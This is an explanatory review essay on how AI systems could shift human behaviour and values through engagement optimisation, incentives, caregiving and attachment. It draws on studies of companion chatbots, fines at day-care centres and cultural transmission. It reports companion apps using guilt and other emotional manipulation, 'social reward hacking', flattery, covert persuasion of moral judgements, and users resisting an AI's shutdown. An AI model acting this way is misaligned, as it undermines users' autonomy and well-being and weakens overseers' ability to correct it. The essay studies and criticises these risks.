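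An AI can win approval with an affectionate goodbye, which doesn't change the user at all and is far easier than reshaping their standards over several years. Training on approval may therefore often produce only flattery. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect this. Its model predicts several user behaviours over several time spans instead of a single reaction, so developers can see which behaviour is inflating the score and penalise it. This should help against empty farewells, but the longer the period a score covers, the more it can also reward lasting changes in the user.

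Some companies optimise for engagement openly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta tuned companion chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. In week-long tests after the launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because signals from users were too noisy. Over the 15 versions, preachy replies became about 31% less common and replies with a positive tone about 33% more common. Each version learned partly from conversations with earlier ones, so a chatbot and its users could gradually adapt to each other without anyone intending it, though week-long tests can't show whether this happened.

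Competition for an audience can also reward dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, though mostly from low levels. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the largest relative increase (188.6%). In the other model's posts, the same training reduced it from 7.78% to 5.53%.

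Ratings from users suggest that they often like influence that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations rated by users of the chatbot Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users' value judgments or actions showed signs of actual distortion, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

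The same study tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models stand in for human raters during training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples. As the samples grew, the share of disempowering replies among its picks did not fall, and it did not rise much. Ordinary training with such a model seems to remove much of the pressure towards disempowering replies found in raw user ratings, but it does not push models away from them.

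### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI schemed and no company chased engagement. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so firms have reason to make what people want and workers have money to buy it. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has pushed even autocracies to educate their citizens and keep some public support. If AI does the work instead, these pressures weaken without anyone deciding to remove them.

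The part of the argument about culture bears most directly on values. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. All of them have needed human hosts, so a practice that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when the community failed. This limit was loose, since ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide, but it ruled out the worst cases over the long run.

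AI could weaken that limit by creating cultural material, passing it on and selecting what spreads. Variants that AI systems can easily understand and reproduce would spread more, whether or not they were good for people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

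People would have good reasons to let AI into their culture. AI companions supply patience and affection, which are often scarce, and once much of social life runs through AI, avoiding AI puts people at a disadvantage. Change could also come too fast for people to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness societies slowly learned towards spam and online radicalisation.

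In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new tools and wider audiences while remaining marginal within modern states. They do not think this is obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people much less able to steer their culture. They note that culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it.

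This argument explains how values could change without anyone wanting them to, but it doesn't predict which values would spread. Values that machines pass on easily may never take hold in people, and those that do may not make people calm or dependent. Kulveit and colleagues expect that faster cultural change could make politics more polarising and morals more absolutist, which would be very different from the gentle future in the scenario.

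In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios don't specify their social mechanisms. They include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them, and they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on their interpretation of events. Customers who believe a sound bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause social upheaval before such AI exists. He expects movements and counter-movements to form, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. Some people would grow attached to AI, while others would show reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to their freedom.

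Much of this criticism is fair. When Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, they answer with another loop that makes the risk worse, in which pressure on one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws. But Jedlička goes too far in saying that the scenario contains only reinforcing feedback, because cultural antibodies are a form of resistance. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether resistance would form quickly enough, and neither paper measures how fast it forms.

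### An AI that serves a few people

Resistance could give rulers a reason to shape people. An AI that faithfully served a few owners whom nobody could remove would need no motive of its own to do this, because it would act on theirs. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have relied on widespread voluntary compliance to keep order and collect taxes. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and AI would give it new ways to influence what they believed and did.

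Personalised AI would be a natural tool for shaping people's values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for such systems, but warns that a model with information about a user's values and vulnerabilities could gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objectives become the user's own wishes. It presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

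Rulers who relied on people as workers and soldiers would want loyalty and effort from them, and shaping their values might take fewer resources than policing them. If machines did all that work, including the policing, the rulers would mainly want people not to interfere. They could achieve that by keeping people content or by using force, and if they needed nothing from people, they might neglect them.

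## Changing behaviour and values with incentives

An AI with a motive to shape people also needs an effective way to do it, which is the subject of the argument's second claim. The most obvious way is to pay them, and an AI that managed most of an economy would have plenty to pay with. Payments often change what people do, but it is much harder to show that they change what people value, partly because the same paid act can have very different causes.

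### Compliance, habit and value

Suppose a steering AI pays Marek for every Sunday visit to his elderly father. He used to go about once a month and now goes every week. He may be complying, going for the money. Visiting may have become a habit, triggered by familiar cues such as the end of Sunday lunch. Or he may have come to believe that a son should look after his father, which would be a changed value.

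| | What keeps Marek visiting | How an observer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The payment | When the payment stops, he soon goes back to one visit a month |
| Habit | Familiar cues | When the payment stops, he keeps going. When his employer moves his shift to Sundays, the visits lapse and he hardly notices |
| Value | A standard by which he judges himself | When the payment stops and his shift moves, he finds another day. He defends the visits to friends who call them a waste of time, and teaches his children to do the same for him |

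Experiments on incentives mostly test for compliance by measuring what people do after payments end. Few run long enough to show what participants teach their children.

### How a reward can weaken a motive

Paying a person to do something can weaken the reasons they already had for doing it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Sunday visit takes Marek 4 units of effort, and his affection and sense of duty are worth 5, so he would go without payment. If a payment worth 2 simply added to his own motive, the total would be 7. But if the payment makes the visit feel like a job, his own motive might drop from 5 to 1. The total is then 3, and he stays at home. If the AI stops paying, only 1 is left, so he has less reason to go than before the payments began.

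Economists call this crowding out. A payment of 5 would get Marek back on the bus, since 1 plus 5 is 6, but he would then be going mainly for the money. The opposite, crowding in, would happen if the paid visits made him fonder of his father and raised his own motive to 6.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviews fifty experiments and reports that incentives meant to encourage socially useful behaviour sometimes backfire, or work less well than they would on purely selfish people. In these experiments, incentives commonly weakened people's social motives (crowding out) and less often strengthened them (crowding in).

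Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four mechanisms, all of which could affect Marek. People draw conclusions from an incentive about whoever introduced it, so he might decide that the AI considers him a negligent son. People also take cues from an incentive about how to behave, so he may start to see a family visit as an errand. If he dislikes being controlled, he may feel that the payment threatens his autonomy. Incentives can also affect how people learn new preferences. This mechanism is the closest to value shaping, because the other three could work entirely through how Marek sees this particular scheme.

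Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies limit crowding out, and can even make incentives and social motives reinforce each other. An AI that knew what Marek would find insulting could presumably design its payments to avoid it.

### Fines at the day-care centre

The best-known field study of an incentive that backfired is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents had not come.

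After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

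| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at about twice its old level, and stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. In the first, parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and they might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would follow, and they still believed this after it ended. In the second, parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they kept treating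 it as a service after the fine was removed.

Parents may have kept arriving late after the fine ended only because they had learned that lateness was safe, in which case their values hadn't changed. Or they may have stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher late. That would be a small change in their standards within weeks, but in the opposite direction from what the fine was meant to encourage. Since either explanation is possible, behaviour that persists after a payment or fine ends is weak evidence that the incentive shaped values. Four weeks of follow-up is also too short to show whether the guilt would have come back.

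The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. They found a similar pattern with rewards. People answering questions from an IQ test did worse when promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer than when nobody mentioned payment for answers. A steering AI could avoid this problem by paying more, but as Marek's case shows, a generous payment can hide the loss of the original motive, and the AI would have to keep paying to get the same behaviour.

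### A paid change that partly lasted

Some changes in behaviour last after the payments for them end. *Financial incentives for maintaining postpartum smoking abstinence* (Ussher, Best and colleagues, 2026) followed up a trial of 462 women in England who had stopped smoking during pregnancy with financial incentives. One group received only the usual care after the birth. A second group could also earn up to £60 in shopping vouchers over three months by staying off cigarettes, and a friend or relative who supported them could earn the same. A third group had the same offer plus up to £180 more over the following nine months.

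A year after the birth, when the longer scheme ended, tests confirmed that 39.6% of the women in it had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 28.2% of those with usual care. After three to four years, the figures were 16.4% for the year-long scheme, 12.3% for the three-month scheme and 7.4% for usual care. The year-long voucher group was still ahead, but its success rate had fallen by more than half.

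Even this lead is uncertain. It narrowly missed the trial's strict threshold for statistical significance once Ussher and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education. They also counted women they could not reach as smokers, which may have exaggerated the lead because they lost touch with more of the usual-care group.

Other trials of incentives for quitting have had similar results overall. A review article, *Vaping cessation interventions*, cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies with 21,600 participants, which found high-certainty evidence that incentives improve long-term quit rates. The article also describes a 2024 trial with 320 people of low socioeconomic status, in which payments made no significant difference after 26 weeks.

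The English women had already quit and used a stop-smoking service, so the vouchers probably helped them do something they wanted to do anyway. Staying off cigarettes did not require them to think differently about smoking. It would be harder for an AI to get people to give up something they valued.

### Incentives that a machine adjusts

A steering AI could fit incentives to each person, adjust them after every response, and spread them across many services. Researchers have tested the first two on a small scale.

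Fitting an incentive to the person can make it much more effective, even without AI. In *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2025) studied payments for exercise among 6,800 adults with diabetes and high blood pressure in urban India. Letting people choose from a menu of step targets and cash rewards made the payments 80% more effective than a single scheme for everyone, at no extra cost. The menu worked about as well as using extensive data about people to choose a scheme for them. A detailed file on every citizen might therefore help an AI less than one would expect.

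Larger rewards also bring diminishing returns. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an online platform rewarded users for uploading videos. Each reward was roughly double the one below it, but the additional gain in participation shrank from 3.19% to 2.10% and then to 1.39%.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave an early demonstration of continuous adjustment in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They used data from 484 people playing a simple game to train a neural network to predict players' choices. With this network as a simulated player, they trained another program, the adversary, to steer its choices. They then let the adversary set the rewards for 157 real people.

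In each round, players chose one of two squares and found out whether they had won a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it still got people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It assigned the target's rewards in rounds when players were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when players were unlikely to choose that one.

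A second game is closer to the case of a caring AI. Over ten rounds, players could invest money with the adversary. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to maximise its own earnings, it returned a lot at first to win players' trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. When they trained it to make the two sides' earnings equal, it produced fairer results than random repayments. The same method could therefore serve a benevolent AI or an exploitative one.

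Later work suggests that this kind of steering does not need much machine learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) used a hand-written rule in a very similar game. The rule rewarded players at regular intervals for staying with the target and broke off the pattern when they tried the alternative. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, though they won no more than they would have by choosing at random. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), however, reports that quantitative models of how people learn were the most successful way to shape behaviour in its task.

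People also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues report that 36% of the people they analysed resisted this kind of steering, and that a person's earlier behaviour helped predict how susceptible they would be. An AI could use such predictions to concentrate on the people easiest to steer, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to single out gullible users. George and colleagues propose using the same analysis to check behavioural records for signs of steering, but an unaccountable AI could refuse access to those records.

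Machines that adapt how they influence people have since moved into everyday settings, though they often use messages rather than payments. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a language model wrote and updated messages about saving electricity and hot water in a five-week trial with 233 university residents in Beijing. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a trial with 6.4 million users during a national tax season, half of whom received messages managed by AI agents. The tax trial measured when people filed their returns and whether they unsubscribed from the emails, which could not be used to tell whether their feelings about paying tax had changed.

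None of these experiments spread incentives across a person's whole life. In the laboratory games, the program controlled every reward, whereas most people today answer to employers, friends and relatives who want different things from them. A steering AI that ran incomes, clinics and schools would have control closer to the program's. It could reward Marek's visits with a shorter wait at the clinic or a better flat, and he might never notice the connection. If he did, his resentment could spread from one service to all the others.

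### How far incentives support the second claim

A preference for the left-hand square is not a value, because players have no reason to defend it and can forget it as soon as the game ends. The laboratory results may not even carry over to everyday choices. Nudges are subtle changes in how people encounter a choice, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis that found their average effect was negligible after correcting for the tendency to publish successes.

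Hidden steering also has to stay hidden to avoid provoking people who dislike being controlled. This is easy in a game that lasts a few minutes. Over decades, neighbours would compare what the AI offered them, and some would work out what it was rewarding.

The evidence on incentives therefore supports the second claim well if it is about behaviour, but only weakly if it is about values. Incentives can change what people do while the rewards last, and sometimes for years afterwards if people already wanted the change. The experiments give little reason to think that payment alone would make people adopt a new standard and teach it to their children.

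Payment might still change values indirectly. Franklin and colleagues argue that new behaviour can create new preferences, and a reward could keep someone doing something long enough for that to happen. After ten years of paid Sundays with his father, Marek might love him more, or he might expect a fee for every kindness. Ussher and colleagues' follow-up lasted less than four years and measured smoking, so it can't show which is more likely. An AI that relied on incentives alone should probably expect to keep paying.

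## Changing values through care and attachment

The AI could also stop paying Marek and look after his father, Josef, itself. Suppose Josef has had a stroke, and for six years the AI cooks for him, manages his medicines, listens to his stories and notices when he is low. Care here means meeting someone's needs over time within a relationship, and people in such a relationship can worry about disappointing the one who cares for them.

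A payment gives Josef a reason to act. Care could change what he values, by several routes:

- Trust. The AI has been right about his medicines for years, so he believes it when it tells him that his old friends are bad for him.
- Imitation. It never raises its voice, and he starts to look down on people who do.
- Gratitude. He feels that he owes it something, and he has little to offer except agreement.
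- Dependence. He can't manage without it, so he would rather not think badly of it.
- Approval. It sounds warmer after he has had a quiet day, and he comes to want quiet days.

Research on people supports some of this. Kirk and colleagues cite studies which found that people took advice more readily from those they felt close to, and that closeness impaired their judgement. They suggest that users might also feel indebted to an AI or want to please it. Care may also avoid some of the crowding out that payments cause, because help given freely doesn't look like an attempt to buy anything.

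Parents also use incentives, but Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes these as a short-term tactic rather than the foundation of care. One of his examples is the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she began force-feeding him water.

### Two kinds of care

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik describes "the intelligence of care". Parents, grandparents and teachers pass on the values of earlier generations. They also give children a protected place to explore and invent new goals, since each generation faces a slightly different world. Children may even reject what their carers taught them. Gopnik was writing about how people might one day raise intelligent machines, but her description also suggests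 a standard for AI that raises children: shaping a child's values is a normal part of good care, provided that the child becomes able to disagree.

Christian adds that true care helps people to look after each other and, eventually, to need no care. His example of care that fails is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a Machine feeds and treats them. They kill any baby that seems too strong at birth, because an athlete could never be happy living this way. Christian concludes that a carer must accept people as they are. Shaping people's values can also fit them to the care on offer, though more gently.

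The other kind of care makes leaving harder, whether or not the carer intends this. The same carer can give either kind.

| Carer | Care that prepares someone to do without it | Care that makes leaving harder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Lets two children settle their own quarrel, and steps in only if it turns nasty | Settles every quarrel for them, so they grow up unable to settle one |
| Nurse | Helps a stroke patient practise walking to the bathroom | Uses a wheelchair every time because it is quicker, until his legs are too weak |
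| Pet owner | Trains a dog to stay calm when left alone for an afternoon | Keeps the dog so close that it panics whenever the owner goes out |
| AI tutor | Gives fewer hints as a pupil improves, and suggests that she ask a classmate | Supplies the first sentence of every essay, so she can't start one herself |

The pet owner shows the limits of the contrast. Even a well-trained dog will never live on its own, and an owner who released it to make it independent would be cruel. Once a carer has made someone dependent, continuing the care may be the kindest option left. A nurse may have patients who will never recover. Christian accepts that care for the dying cannot aim at independence, but he thinks it can still prepare people for an experience of their own. Whether the carer preserves the abilities and friendships that the person could still have is therefore a better test of the care than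 whether the person ever leaves.

Good carers also have to refuse some requests. Christian points out that an AI which inferred people's goals from their behaviour would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. He lists several possible grounds for refusing: the carer may have preferences of its own, the person's future self may be grateful, some of her goals may matter more than others, or something may be bad for her whatever she wants. An AI that steers people's values could appeal to any of these. Future gratitude offers the least protection, because a person whose values an AI has successfully shaped may be sincerely grateful.

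### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers should treat the relationship between a person and an AI as part of the alignment problem. They use the term socioaffective alignment for making an AI serve people's goals while taking into account how people and the AI influence each other socially and emotionally.

On their account, it matters little whether the AI feels anything, as long as the user perceives a relationship. A simple program can be enough to create that perception. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. She knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

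Close relationships between people usually have three features. Each person's behaviour affects the other, neither could be swapped for someone else without changing the relationship, and past interactions influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues expect people to perceive more of these features as AI systems remember their users and carry out more tasks for them.

They warn of "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses emotional cues to change what people want or how they see the AI. It gains longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings at the expense of those people's well-being.

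Suppose the developers score Josef's AI on how long he talks to it. During training, it learns that sounding hurt when he says goodnight keeps him talking. He starts to feel guilty about going out and gives up his Thursday card game. With fewer friends to talk to, he talks to the AI more, and its score rises again. Nobody planned this, and Josef may say the AI is the most considerate companion he has ever had.

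Some commercial products already do something like the first step. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps that found five used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The tactics included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement, but a user who stays for a few more messages hasn't necessarily changed his standards.

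Attachment can also make an AI harder to correct. AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" for the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system without it resisting. Kirk and colleagues note that users of companion apps have described heartbreak after a change in the rules on sexual content, and grief when a service closed. If users resisted a shutdown on an AI's behalf, the AI wouldn't need to resist it itself. An elected council might have the legal power to shut down a caring AI and still not dare to use it.

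Kirk and colleagues set out three conflicts that a well-designed AI companion would have to handle: between a person's immediate wishes and her long-term good, between her own choices and those the AI has led her to, and between its company and other people's. They do not conclude that AI companionship is always bad. They suggest, among other things, making some help slightly harder to get so that users keep practising their own skills. This would bring an AI tutor closer to Gopnik's ideal, but scoring a system on how much people use it would encourage the opposite.

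### What trials of AI companions have measured

Their argument relies mainly on anecdotes and research about human relationships. Randomised trials have since tested how daily conversation with an AI affects people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, varied how ChatGPT communicated and what people discussed with it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) examined the companion app Replika. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), a larger British trial, varied how hard an AI tried to befriend people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied relationship advice from chatbots with and without information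 about the user.

| Trial | Participants | Use | Conditions | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika or word games | The word-game group |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; with or without memory | None, but another 1,506 people used the AI only once |
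| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | Memory of earlier chats, information from a survey, or neither | None |

All of these trials tested conversation, which is only a small part of what the AI does for Josef. No participant relied on the chatbot for food, medicine or an income.

Over a few weeks, the conversations had little effect on loneliness or social life. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships compared with playing word games. People who saw Replika as more humanlike did report a bigger impact on their relationships, but this was a correlation within the chatbot group. In the British trial, an AI that sought a relationship had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with one that avoided it (estimated differences of 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations). Talking about emotional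 matters left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off emotionally than talking about politics.

Fang and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the season. Participants who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Long conversations may harm people, or people who are becoming lonely may talk to the chatbot for longer.

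*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed real users over a longer period, surveying people on Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, twice about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. The study has a similar problem, though, because only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users had chosen for themselves whether to use the platform.

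### Attachment can grow as enjoyment fades

The clearest effects in the British trial were on attachment. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. They could adjust its strength. At one extreme the AI was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed feelings and shared stories about itself.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness at the end of each week's conversations, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and about 3 points higher on reliance on the AI. They were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

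People enjoyed relationship-seeking AI less as time went on. In the first session, they found it 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because they had come to find relationship-avoiding AI more engaging. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after about twelve more sessions. Sadness at parting from the AI rose over the same four weeks, mostly in the last one, when people were about to lose access.

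Kirk and colleagues compare this to how "wanting" and "liking" can separate in addiction. In their sample, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI. When they compared emotional conversations with relationship-seeking AI against political conversations with relationship-avoiding AI, the estimate was one more for every 11. But they classified people only by whether each rating was rising or falling, so some may have changed very little.

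Attachment increased with the AI's warmth up to a moderate setting, then fell at the highest one, where the AI may have seemed insincere. This drop gives users little protection, because an AI trained on their reactions would tend to find the moderate setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak.

Other results are evidence against a simple account of growing dependence. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used plain text were more emotionally dependent than those who used the more humanlike, engaging voice, by an estimated 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. This difference disappeared with heavier use, and average dependence was low, at 1.45 after the first week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises a follow-up four weeks after the Replika trial ended, which found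 the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

The trials also give little support to the idea that an AI becomes irreplaceable by knowing its user. In the British trial, memory of earlier conversations made the AI seem slightly more like a friend but had almost no other effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whether or not it knew anything about them. Those with a personalised chatbot were at first less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a stranger seems to know them, and that the feeling may wear off. An AI that began caring for people by displaying everything it knew about them might therefore put them off at first.

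### Did anyone's values change?

Becoming attached to an AI is different from adopting its standards. People can miss a flattering friend without wanting to live as he does. Studies by Fang and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano measured social life, loneliness and feelings about the chatbot, but not values.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer by asking what people consider acceptable. After five days, participants agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to seek care or friendship from chatbots, by almost half a point on the rating scale in each case, and to share intimate information with them, by about three-quarters of a point. These judgments are a kind of standard, and they shifted in the direction the scenario requires. But participants may only have become less uneasy about something unfamiliar, and no comparison group answered the same questions twice without using a chatbot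 in between.

Participants in two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had information from the survey did not. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot using such information seems more like a machine, and so replaces human advisers less easily.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more indirect change. People who used an AI that flattered and agreed with them became less satisfied with their real social lives, though they did not spend less time with others. The drop was linked to how close the AI came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. They may have begun to hold their friends to a new standard, which would be value shaping on a small scale. Talking to the AI about their quarrels may also have lowered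 their opinion of the other person. The measure of satisfaction can't separate these explanations.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that measured moral judgements directly. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and four with a control chatbot. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings. It could make the ratings stricter or more lenient, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shifts were even larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them.

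These effects are very large, but the sample was very small and persuasion more often fades than grows, so the results need replicating. Participants changed their judgements of four scenarios, which is less than adopting a new standard for judging their own lives, and a friend with a good counter-argument might reverse the change. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable, so affection did not produce the effect.

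This leaves open whether attachment makes an AI more persuasive. An AI can make people attached to it and can apparently change some moral judgements, but the scenario needs attachment to make those changes stronger or longer-lasting. The British trial could help to answer this, because every week participants talked with their AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results in a separate paper. If the relationship-seeking versions moved people's moral judgements further than the cold ones did, that would be much better evidence that attachment strengthens persuasion than any measure of sadness at parting.

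### Children raised with AI

Adults like Josef come to an AI with decades of earlier relationships, and the trials recruited only adults. Children are a harder case because they are still forming the standards they might use to judge the AI.

Many young people already use these systems. Kirk and colleagues' trial paper mentions reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, though this figure doesn't show how many rely on them. The paper also mentions lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, but a lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death.

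The trials with adults don't show that children would respond in the same way, only more strongly. Among Fang and colleagues' participants, whose average age was about 40, older people were more likely to end up emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This isn't direct evidence about a six-year-old, but it is a reason not to treat youth as the only source of risk.

AI toys, tutors and companions could affect children in different ways. A talking toy might become part of a child's earliest games, before she has a clear idea of what a machine is. A companion competes with friends, who get bored, want a turn and sometimes sulk. A tutor has a teacher's authority and decides what to praise. Kirk and colleagues' paper on socioaffective alignment cites research linking excessive praise to narcissism in children. If developers scored a tutor on its pupils' ratings, it would have an incentive to praise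 too much.

Children might also lose chances to care for others. Christian describes experiments in which 18-month-olds, unprompted, helped an adult who could not reach something or open a door. A machine that never needs help gives a child no practice at helping. Christian also discusses Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", in which a father proposes to switch off the automated house that looks after his family, and the children ask whether they would have to tie their own shoes.

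Only long studies could show whether these concerns are justified. Such a study might assign some children a tutor that gradually withdraws its help and others a tutor that does not, then follow both groups into adulthood. It would need to record what they could do without the tutor, whom they turned to when in trouble, and which of the tutor's values they still held after meeting people who rejected those values.

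No such study could have finished by 2026. Conversational AI became widely popular with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. A child born then is now three, and one who was starting school at five is about nine. Gopnik's standard for good care is that children can grow up to reject what their carers taught them, and most children don't seriously try to do that until adolescence.

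## How changed values pass to the next generation

The argument's third claim is that changed values outlast the people who first adopted them. The steering AI has led Ines, who has two nieces, to value calm above company. If her nieces grow up with the old values, the AI has to start again with them and later with their children, but if they pick up hers, the change can accumulate.

Children can adopt values from their parents (parental transmission) or from teachers, friends, media and machines (outside transmission). How much an AI could change a society over a century depends largely on which kind of transmission is stronger and on what parents do when their children's values start to diverge from their own.

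### How parents and outsiders compete

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) presents a widely used model of this process. In its simplest form, the model has two rival values, and each parent has one child. The child adopts the parent's value with probability *d* and otherwise copies a random person outside the family. If a share *q* of the population holds the old value, a child whose parent holds it will also hold it with probability *d + (1 − d)q*.

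With *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, a child whose parents hold the old value has a 95% chance of keeping it. The 5% who switch make up 4.5% of all children. Of the children whose parents hold the rival value, 45% switch the other way, which is also 4.5% of all children. The switches cancel out, so the old value stays at 90%. Its share changes only if one group of parents passes on its value more reliably than the other.

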